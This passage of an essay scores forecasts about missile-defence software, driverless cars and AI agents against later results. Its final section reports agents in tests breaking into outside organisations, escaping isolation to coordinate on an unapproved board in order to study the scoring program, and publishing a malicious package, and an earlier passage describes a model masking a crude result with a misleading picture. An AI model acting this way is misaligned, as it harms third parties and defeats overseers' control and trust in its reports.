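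The missile-defence programme's main answer was to divide the work among many small groups of sensors and weapons. The Eastport Study Group, which advised the programme in 1985, recommended that each group defend one sector and send only summaries to the level above. Without central coordination, two interceptors might attack the same missile, but the study group estimated that even a completely uncoordinated defence would need only 20% more weapons. The Heritage Foundation added that people would decide when to start the battle, and that simulated attacks could test the software realistically because a computer can't distinguish a simulation from a war.

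Dividing the system up would have made each program simpler and prevented one broken computer from disabling the rest. It would have offered less protection against a wrong assumption about the enemy, because thousands of interceptors running the same program would all share that assumption. The argument about simulation has a similar weakness. The computer may be unable to distinguish a simulated attack from a real one, but someone still has to invent the simulated attack and may not think of what the enemy will do.

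The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research office, took a position between the two sides. Its *SDI* (1988) called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing was difficult. In a passage that the Heritage Foundation quotes, it found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. It defined catastrophic failure as losing 90% of performance. The Heritage Foundation fairly objected that newspapers had misread "significant" as "likely", when it meant large enough to take seriously. Parnas served on the study's advisory panel, but so did people from defence contractors, and the missile-defence programme's chief scientist was an invited observer.

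The same assessment found that a first phase might be technically deployable between 1995 and 2000, given optimistic assumptions such as extraordinarily fast research and production. Once deployed, it might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads.

The United States never built the system, so most of these claims can't be scored:

| Claim | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|
| Nobody could trust the software without realistic testing (Parnas) | No. The decision not to build the system doesn't prove him right, because governments also abandon sound designs |
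| A decentralised system would be reliable enough (Heritage Foundation) | No, for the same reason |
| A first phase might be deployable in 1995–2000 on optimistic assumptions (Office of Technology Assessment) | No. The government did not carry out the rapid development that it assumed |
| A first phase would follow in the mid to late 1990s (the programme's proposal) | As a schedule, yes: it was a miss. As a claim about what the technology could do, no |

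### What tests added, and why the dates stayed confident

The land vehicle's targets could be checked much earlier than a ten-year sales forecast, which can be wrong for most of a decade before anyone can prove it. By the end of 1987 an outsider could compare three years of results with the plan and see that the vehicle still had to quadruple its road speed within three years. The targets also specified a task and a setting, which Hayes-Roth's prediction of autonomous expert systems did not. Their weakness was that the vehicle's builders knew the test route in advance and could prepare for it.

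The desert races removed much of that advantage. In 2005 DARPA closed the area to the teams from late July and revealed the exact route only two hours before the start. Every vehicle faced the same course, and DARPA published how far each one got. The report on the 2004 race also gave the cause of each failure, which sellers of expert systems rarely did. But the races measured capability on a single day, and DARPA could decide what counted as success. It said the 2004 race had achieved its goals of attracting new people and speeding up research, though no vehicle had completed a tenth of the course.

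Even with better tests, the people who paid for research still wanted dates. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office in 1983, wanted to fund general advances in computing and thought it foolish to promise particular machines. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed politicians would not pay for a "technology base" unless they knew what it would do for a commander in the field and when. Cooper put the three applications at the centre of the proposal, and Congress provided the money.

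This creates a selection bias in the record. If a plan needs confident dates to win funding, the plans that become official programmes will be more confident than researchers in general. For the land vehicle, we have a rough estimate of the bias. Clinton Kelly, who organised the applications for Cooper, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers far too conservative and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected and the two sides compromised, so the targets were higher than the people who understood the problem best had thought reasonable.

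## Driverless cars: promised dates and cars on the road

After the desert races, companies took driverless cars onto public roads, and from 2012 their executives announced when customers could expect them. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* lists 26 forecasts made from 2012 to 2017, with the source of each. Of these, 23 gave a date of 2025 or earlier.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026), a roboticist who has built and sold factory robots, checked a similar table of 20 dates that industry executives had given by 2017 for Level 4 and Level 5 cars. Eighteen of the dates had passed, and he judged that none of those forecasts had come true. He also marks the companies that later withdrew or postponed their dates.

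Whether "none" is fair depends largely on how Waymo's taxis are classified. They carry passengers with nobody else in the car, but Brooks doesn't accept them as Level 4 because remote staff sometimes tell a stuck car what to do. That is a stricter test than most of the forecasters had in mind. A taxi that needs remote help only in exceptional cases still runs unattended within limits, and by that standard a few forecasts from those years came true on time.

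### What the companies meant

The dates are hard to compare because the companies promised different things. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*, from 2017, recorded what several of them meant by "autonomous". With those definitions and the details in Driverless Future's list, the main forecasts look like this:

| Forecast | Degree of autonomy | Setting | Scale | Due |
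|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Sergey Brin), 2012 | Unattended, extent not stated | Not stated | Cars on the market | 2018 |
| Nissan (Andy Palmer), 2013 | Unattended, extent not stated | City traffic included, without detailed 3D maps | Cars for consumers | 2020 |
| Tesla (Elon Musk), 2014 | Unattended in general | Any trip, with the owner asleep | Not stated | 2019 or 2020, plus two or three years for approval |
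| Tesla (Musk), 2015 | Unattended, extent not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 2018, plus one to three years for approval |
| Toyota, 2015 | At least supervised | Motorways | First models | 2020 |
| Ford (Mark Fields), 2016 | Unattended within limits | Mapped parts of major cities | High-volume fleets | 2021 |
| nuTonomy, 2016 | Unattended within limits | Singapore, then ten cities | Taxi fleets | 2018 and 2020 |
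| Lyft (John Zimmer), 2016 | Unattended within limits | Nationwide, with limits on speed, weather and roads | Most Lyft rides | 2021 |
| GM, for its subsidiary Cruise, 2017 | Unattended within limits | Dense cities | Commercial taxi service | 2019 |

Toyota promised the least: a car that would join a motorway and change lanes without driver input, but might still need a driver to watch the road. Ford's promise sounded much bigger because the car would have no steering wheel or pedals, but it would drive itself only where Ford could keep extremely detailed street maps up to date. Musk's 2014 forecast, the boldest, was that an owner could "get in the car, go to sleep and wake up at your destination".

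Some executives changed the meaning of a forecast as its date approached. In January 2013, Carlos Ghosn of Nissan expected driverless cars by the end of the decade. By 2016, according to a later Quartz timeline, he was predicting an "autonomous" car for city streets in 2020 and a "driverless" one "probably" in 2025. He had kept the 2020 date but moved the driverless car back by five years.

### What was on the road by late 2026

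| Operator | Vehicles | Where | Use | Anyone in the car besides passengers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Over 4,000 | 15 US cities | About 500,000 paid rides a week | No |
| Tesla | 811 authorised in Texas in October; over 1,500 registered there in November | Parts of six US metropolitan areas in October, then San Antonio | Nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September | A safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area; no one in the driverless fleet |
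| Zoox (Amazon) | No figure | Small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, as of January | Free rides for people who apply | No |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | No figure | Mainly Chinese cities | Over 250,000 rides a week in October 2025 | No |

The Waymo figures come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation. Regulatory data support them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. If Waymo's national total was near 500,000 rides a week, about 70% of them were in California.

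The cars are just as concentrated. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and over 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in San Antonio and in Denver. The service areas in the 12 regions with estimates total about 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.04% of US land. Land area understates the size of the service, because so many trips take place in big cities, but it shows that operating in 15 cities is still far from operating everywhere.

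Tesla's fleet is harder to count because a registered car may not be in use. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the company had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports that, as of October, the state had authorised 362 Model Ys and 449 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, to run without a driver.

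*Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) puts Waymo's total above 300 million miles, roughly 150 times Tesla's. The gap in weekly mileage is smaller. For one week in October, Tesla's taxis covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin, but *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was driving seven times as far as Tesla each week nationally.

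### A loose test and a strict one

A loose criterion for these forecasts is a ride by a paying passenger with no driver or safety monitor in the car. The ride must be provided by the company the forecast was about, or by any company if the forecast was about the industry. Waymo met this criterion in 2020, when it opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Cruise met it in San Francisco in 2022 and Tesla in Texas in 2026. A strict criterion is general use in most places. No company had met it by the end of 2026, so the ratios based on it are minimums.

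| Forecast | Due | Loose: year met | Loose: lateness ratio | Strict: lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's chief executive on the industry, 2017 | 2021 | 2020 | 0.8 | At least 2.3 |
| A GM executive on the industry, 2016 | 2020 | 2020 | 1.0 | At least 2.5 |
| Google, 2012 | 2018 | 2020 | 1.3 | At least 2.3 |
| GM for Cruise, 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2.5 | At least 4.5 |
| Tesla, 2015 | 2018 | 2026 | 3.7 | At least 3.7 |
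| Ford, 2016 | 2021 | Not by 2026 | At least 2.0 | At least 2.0 |

Two of the six forecasts were correct under the loose criterion, and Google's came true only two years late. None was correct under the strict criterion.

Both criteria give unfair results for some forecasts. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said only that fully autonomous cars would be "on the road" within four years, so it seems harsh to mark him wrong because they had not reached places such as Nebraska. The loose criterion, however, is too lenient on Google. Brin spoke of putting cars on the market, and if he meant cars people could buy, Google has never done it. Ford did not keep even its limited promise of high-volume service in parts of cities. Brooks recounts that Ford and Volkswagen instead closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion.

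A criterion can also rest on a feature that turns out not to matter much. Adrian Lund, who headed an American insurers' research institute, defined an autonomous vehicle as one with no steering wheel or pedals, which he equated with Level 5. Quartz listed his forecast date as 2026. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin that year, but it works only in a limited area, so it is Level 4 at most.

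### Tesla's promises since 2016

Tesla has made more dated promises than any other company, and several came with numbers.

| Promise | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Tesla will drive itself across the United States | 2016 | End of 2017 | Still outstanding in 2019 |
| More than a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | None |
| Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, in some areas | July 2025 | End of 2025 | None; the new date is the second quarter of 2027 |
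| 500 robotaxis in Austin | October 2025 | End of 2025 | 37 in March 2026, of which at most eight ran without a monitor |
| Robotaxis in six more cities | 2025 | End of 2025 | None, by Brooks's account |
| "Millions" of robotaxis | October 2026 | "Coming months" | Over 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 |

When Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. By October, according to Brooks, the fleet of about 30 cars had reported at least seven accidents. That month Musk promised 500 cars by the end of the year, but in November he said instead that the fleet would double, to about 60.

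Tesla's first robotaxi rides without a monitor in the car took place in January 2026. However, SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* describes a second Tesla following the taxi, probably with staff ready to intervene. Tesla did not explain what the second car was for. If its crew could stop the taxi, the ride was supervised, as DARPA's desert races arguably were. In March, Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported that a website that tracks the cars had counted eight without monitors at the peak and only four in the previous 30 days. The site may have missed some cars, but it is unlikely to have missed hundreds.

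The number then rose quickly. Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in July, and the total was over a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By October Texas had authorised more than 500 driverless Teslas. If most of them were in Austin, Musk's promise of 500 came true within about a year, instead of the two or three months he allowed. That is a lateness ratio of up to 6, though the delay was less than a year. The 2019 forecast of over a million robotaxis in 2020 was wrong by a million, and even in November 2026 the fleet was only about 0.15% of the promised size.

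Tesla changed its promise about customers' own cars when it postponed the date. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* points out that in 2025 Musk had spoken of unsupervised driving for personal use. In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, instead said that owners could add their cars to Tesla's taxi network, and that the cars would drive unsupervised only where that network already operated.

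Tesla announced in October 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. It has since told customers with HW3, a computer it introduced in 2019, that their cars can't drive without supervision, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. The supervised version has 1.74 million subscribers, which is a large deployment of driver assistance but not the full self-driving Tesla forecast.

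Tesla's shorter-term and more specific promises have been more accurate. In October 2026 the company said it would extend the taxi service to other cities before the end of the year, and the service opened in San Antonio on 9 November.

### Why the dates slipped

The main difficulty for driverless cars was not ordinary driving but the odd situations that a driver meets once a year or once in a lifetime. If one such situation comes up every 10,000 miles, a test car that drives 100 miles a day will meet it about once in 100 days, so a small test fleet can look nearly finished. A fleet of 4,000 taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, will meet it about 40 times a day.

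Waymo still encountered such situations in 2026, six years after it opened to the public. In May a flood washed one of its cars off a road in San Antonio, and the company issued a recall. On 5 November three Waymos drove into roadworks on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass a line of police cars that were slowing traffic. California's motor-vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Waymo bị cấm chạy trên cao tốc*, Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country until it could find a fix. It had already paused freeway trips in May because of roadworks.

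Rare events can also disrupt a whole fleet at once, because the cars all depend on the same few people for help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff. Waymo says its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that staff fell behind and cars stood waiting in the road. City hearings later established that Waymos had stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and that people had to clear about 60 of them by hand. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

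A company needs a great deal of driving to prove that its cars are safe. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be roughly e^(−1.2*n*/100,000,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 250 million miles, so a company would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer than average. A hundred test cars covering 100 miles a day each would take 68 years to drive that far, while four thousand taxis covering the same daily distance would take less than two.

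Proof of this kind therefore comes only after large-scale deployment. Less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner, which is why Waymo cites crashes with injuries and airbag deployments when it compares its cars with human drivers. Tesla has much less evidence. In July it reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That is about 0.15% of the distance in the calculation above, and the count of zero depends on what Tesla considers notable.

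Companies must also repeat much of the work in each new place. According to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026), Waymo begins by mapping the streets and sending out cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. It then admits a limited number of riders, later admits more, and adds harder roads last. Around San Francisco, it drove with people at the wheel for much of 2025 before going driverless along the whole corridor to San Jose, and even then it offered freeway trips only to customers who had signed up for them. Waymo has got further than any other developer, but its approach is slower than the one Nissan assumed in its 2013 forecast. Nissan expected that its cars would not need detailed maps, so it could sell them much as carmakers sell any new model, in every state at once.

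Slow expansion costs money. Each of Waymo's Jaguars retails for at least $57,000, and the company also pays for cleaning, charging, repairs and remote assistance. Nearly half of the miles it drives in California carry no passenger. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but the division containing it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Few companies can afford such losses for long. Cruise was the first company with a regular service in the centre of a major American city, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed Cruise a year later.

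Government approval also affects when driverless cars reach the road, though companies sometimes overstate its role. Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that Waymo needed a final approval before it could open in San Diego. Federal standards are written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. GM asked for an exemption years ago, according to the market-research firm Emerj. Tesla did not ask for one for the Cybercab, and the federal road-safety agency opened an inquiry within hours of the car's first paid rides.

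In 2014 and 2015, Musk forecast that regulatory approval would be the last step, taking a few years after the cars were ready. Texas has allowed autonomous vehicles since 2017, but Tesla carried no passengers there without a monitor until 2026, so regulation can't explain most of the delay in that state. According to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026), Tesla's Elluswamy said in October 2026 that the main obstacles were still technological and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

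### The optimists' reply

Optimists answer that driverless cars arrived a few years late and are now spreading fast, and they have good evidence. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. That is a doubling roughly every seven months. Even Brooks concedes that San Francisco has a service that looks and feels like one he had not expected before 2032, though he objects that people still help the cars.

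Waymo has also kept its most specific promises. It said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, and it opened in all seven. It did less well with a looser target from February 2026, when it said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By October it had grown from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities, but had not yet opened in London or Tokyo. Growth in rides may also have slowed, since the weekly figure in reports late in the year was about the same as in earlier ones, but the later reports may have repeated the company's last announcement.

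The forecasts for taxis support the reply fairly well. nuTonomy expected to have fleets in ten cities by 2020. It didn't, but Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, which gives a lateness ratio of 2.5. Lyft's forecast has fared worse. The company expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by 2021, and in 2019 it moved that date to 2029.

But only three of the 26 forecasts in Driverless Future's list clearly concern taxi or ride-hailing fleets. Many of the others describe cars for sale, such as the Audi that would drive itself by 2020 or the Nissan for consumers. Tesla told owners that the cars they already had would become able to drive themselves. In October 2026, Tesla hoped to deliver its first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, but no carmaker had yet sold Americans a car in which the owner could sleep through the trip.

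## Software agents: forecasts since 2023 and their results

Forecasts about software agents have had much shorter deadlines than forecasts about self-driving cars. Carmakers usually gave themselves three to seven years, while the best-known agent forecasts of 2025 allowed between three months and two and a half years. Several of the agent deadlines have already passed, but much of the evidence comes from the companies that made the forecasts, and those companies choose what to count.

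### Agents that "may" join the workforce

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year, and that they could "materially change" what companies produced. This forecast can't be scored strictly, because "may" covers almost any probability. The rest of the wording is also loose, since one agent at one company would satisfy "first", but "materially" could require a large change.

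The essay doesn't specify how closely people would supervise these agents. A month later, Altman's *Three Observations* described a future programming agent as a fairly junior co-worker that could handle tasks of up to a couple of days but would need "lots of human supervision and direction". In March, Altman said that no one was yet doing agentic coding "for real", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO Altman Says AI Will Lead To Fewer Software Engineers*. By the middle of the year, his *The Gentle Singularity* claimed that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had arrived.

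In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the forecast as a failure a year after Altman made it. He recalled that OpenAI's chief product officer had promised that ChatGPT would do things in the real world, such as fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms.

Altman and Newport can both be right, because they had different work in mind. The forecast was accurate for supervised programming but not for office work in general. By the end of 2025, some programmers had handed nearly all their typing to agents. Results elsewhere were much weaker. In an October 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner (2025), 81% of marketing-technology leaders were testing agents or had already introduced them, but 45% of those with agents in pilots or production said vendors' agents fell short of the promised performance.

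### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more precise forecast on 10 March 2025. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

People who quote the forecast often leave out Amodei's qualification that a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. His forecast was about who would write the code, and it is compatible with close supervision. Like Simon in 1960, he used comparative advantage to argue that people would stay productive as long as they still did some parts of the job. But he also expected machines to eventually take over those parts in every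 industry, which Simon did not, and he gave no date.

He also didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, the forecast was a miss, because nobody has shown an industry-wide share close to 90% in September 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In March 2025, Altman estimated that AI's share was over half in "many companies".

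Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably interpreted Amodei's forecast as applying only to Anthropic. Even so, seven months after the forecast, Redwood doubted that AI was writing 90% of the company's code.

Later figures from Anthropic conflict. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, the company's programming agent, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%". But in June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at over 80% of the code merged (added to the company's shared software) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Cherny may have been counting something other than merged code, or speaking loosely. If he was right, the forecast came true at Anthropic by late January, with a lateness ratio of no more than about 1.8. If the share was still below 90% in May, the ratio is at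 least 2.3.

Even an exact figure for AI's share of code would be a poor measure of how much work people had handed over. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand, then buys an agent that adds 9,000 lines a week of tests and small scripts that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the programmers still write 1,000 lines a week themselves.

The share also doesn't measure how closely people supervised the work. Cherny said he had submitted 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. In an eight-hour day, 27 changes leave less than 18 minutes each for describing the task and checking the result. Other people or programs may have checked them too, but a person working at that pace is supervising lightly. Fortune also reported Amodei saying that some of his engineers had stopped writing code and concentrated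 on editing what the models produced.

In the same talk, Amodei made a bolder forecast that has had less attention. He said that in two, three or "maybe four" years, models would be able to do any remote work that people do, including tasks that take months. He put his confidence at 70% or 80%, making this one of the few forecasts by an AI executive to include a probability. The latest deadline is March 2029. Using the midpoint of 75%, his Brier score will be about 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

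Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the next decade, but a six-month forecast that comes true a year late has a lateness ratio of 3.

### A research intern by September 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Altman added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

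The word "intern" made the forecast vague. Some interns tidy up data and others write publishable papers, so almost any useful system could qualify. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told The Decoder that he meant a system that could be given tasks a person would need a few days to do. He also said he wouldn't yet let AI take charge of designing a whole system.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the goal met. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The original target had not mentioned well-defined tasks or human direction. The new wording may only spell out what OpenAI originally meant. But OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and judged whether it had been met, as Paul Harmon did with his forecasts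 for expert systems.

OpenAI published evidence, some of which weakens the claim to autonomy. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They succeeded more often than in January, across tasks of several lengths. However, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the ones in the definition, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

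The forecast therefore came true on time for a supervised system, by OpenAI's own definition and measurements. The 2028 target will be a better test if OpenAI says beforehand how much human help a "true" researcher may receive.

### Cancelled projects

The best-known pessimistic forecast is still unresolved. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025).

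Nobody can check the percentage without deciding what counts as a project and what counts as a cancellation. For example, a firm might merge a trial into another one or leave it running with no users. Gartner also complained of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine. If projects using relabelled products count, many cancellations would be weak evidence about real agents.

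A 40% cancellation rate would not be unusually bad, either. Most of the expert systems that Gill traced lasted less than five years, and American Express expected about half of its technology fund's projects to fail. If companies cancel 45% of their agent projects by 2027, Gartner's forecast will be correct, but agents may still be doing better than the average new technology.

The same announcement contained two optimistic forecasts for 2028: agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, and 33% of business applications would include agents. Two months later, Gartner (2025) raised the share and brought the date forward by more than a year, predicting that 40% of business applications would have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026. The wording differs slightly, but a task-specific agent is still an agent. The second forecast therefore largely replaces the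 first, though anyone checking the forecasts should keep both.

Only the 15% forecast is really about autonomy. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody counts the decisions people make at work.

| Forecast | Degree of autonomy | Due | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may join the workforce (Altman) | Supervised, by his later description | End of 2025 | Hit in programming, miss more widely |
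| AI writes 90% of the code (Amodei) | At most supervised | September 2025 | Miss; came true late at Anthropic, if at all |
| AI may write essentially all of the code (Amodei) | At most supervised | March 2026 | Doubtful even at Anthropic |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Supervised | September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's own marking |
| 40% of business applications have agents (Gartner) | None stated | End of 2026 | Open |
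| Over 40% of agent projects cancelled (Gartner) | None stated | End of 2027 | Open |
| 15% of work decisions made by agents (Gartner) | Unattended within limits | 2028 | Open, and hard to measure |
| AI can do any remote work (Amodei) | Concerns capability | By March 2029 | Open |

### How far companies have gone

Companies other than AI developers are also adopting agents, though more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The survey relies on firms' own reports, and adoption rates, like sales of expert systems, don't show how autonomous the systems are.

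Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to autonomy. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads, so it still counts as supervised work on the scale of four degrees.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded. An experiment by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gives a reason to be cautious about such methods. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, the team built an AI judge to assess freelance work and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. On two newer models, the judge was far too generous:

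| Model | Work that human evaluators accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which suggests that an AI rater may measure the direction of change better than the level, and that the rise from under 1% is more reliable than the 26% figure. These results don't prove that the companies' figures are too high, because judging a 3D model is different from judging whether an experiment ran.

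### The Remote Labor Index

The freelance work came from the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI, a data company. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It is the closest available test of Amodei's forecast about remote work.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects, chosen from 550 that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and sound effects. They took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and about $633. On each project, an agent receives the client's instructions and files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

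The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 out of 240. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 10 November it was 41.3%, or 99 projects, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.3% and 20.8%.

That is a doubling about every three months. One more doubling would take the best score to 83%, and a second would take it past 100%, which is impossible, so the rate has to fall soon. The record also depends on a single model, which scored almost twice as high as the next-best model.

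Some of the improvement came from changes to the test conditions. At launch, the researchers allowed agents to spend up to $30 on computing for each project. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. By then, agents could also use more than 30 professional programs, work for up to 24 hours and get criticism from a second agent before submitting their work. These changes make the test more realistic, since a real client would use the best set-up available. But they also mean the 2025 scores probably understate what the older models could do.

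If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Most attempts cost less than the limit, and a smaller share of the newer model's attempts fail. But the client also has to check which results are good. An agent that succeeds 41% of the time still fails on most projects, and some failures are hard to spot. When asked to design a bathroom in 3D, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude model along with an attractive AI-generated picture that would have misled a client who didn't check the model.

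The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do, including projects that involve talking to the client, physical work or results that take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected systems with higher scores to be more useful, but argued that even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks were too self-contained.

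So far, clients are still hiring freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on the same day as the November scores, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work, and the budget finding covers only AI-related projects.

### Research without a supervisor

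Other tests have used tasks without a ready-made brief. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

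Two cases are too few to give a success rate, the judges might have favoured their own way of answering the question, and stronger models have appeared since. But the pattern fits OpenAI's evidence, in which agents did well-defined tasks and people decided what was worth doing. The results are compatible with an automated intern and count against an automated researcher having arrived by the summer.

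In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular tasks of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards they expect of people. When one researcher had earlier tried AI on his own work, it failed every task. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. This is not the share of tasks they finished, since a report with sound calculations and a misleading main chart might earn most of the marks and still be unfit to publish.

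### Autonomy nobody ordered

In 2026 some agents also did more than anyone had asked of them. In July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

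Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. During tests that went back to April, its models had broken into three real organisations because someone had set up the tests wrongly. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

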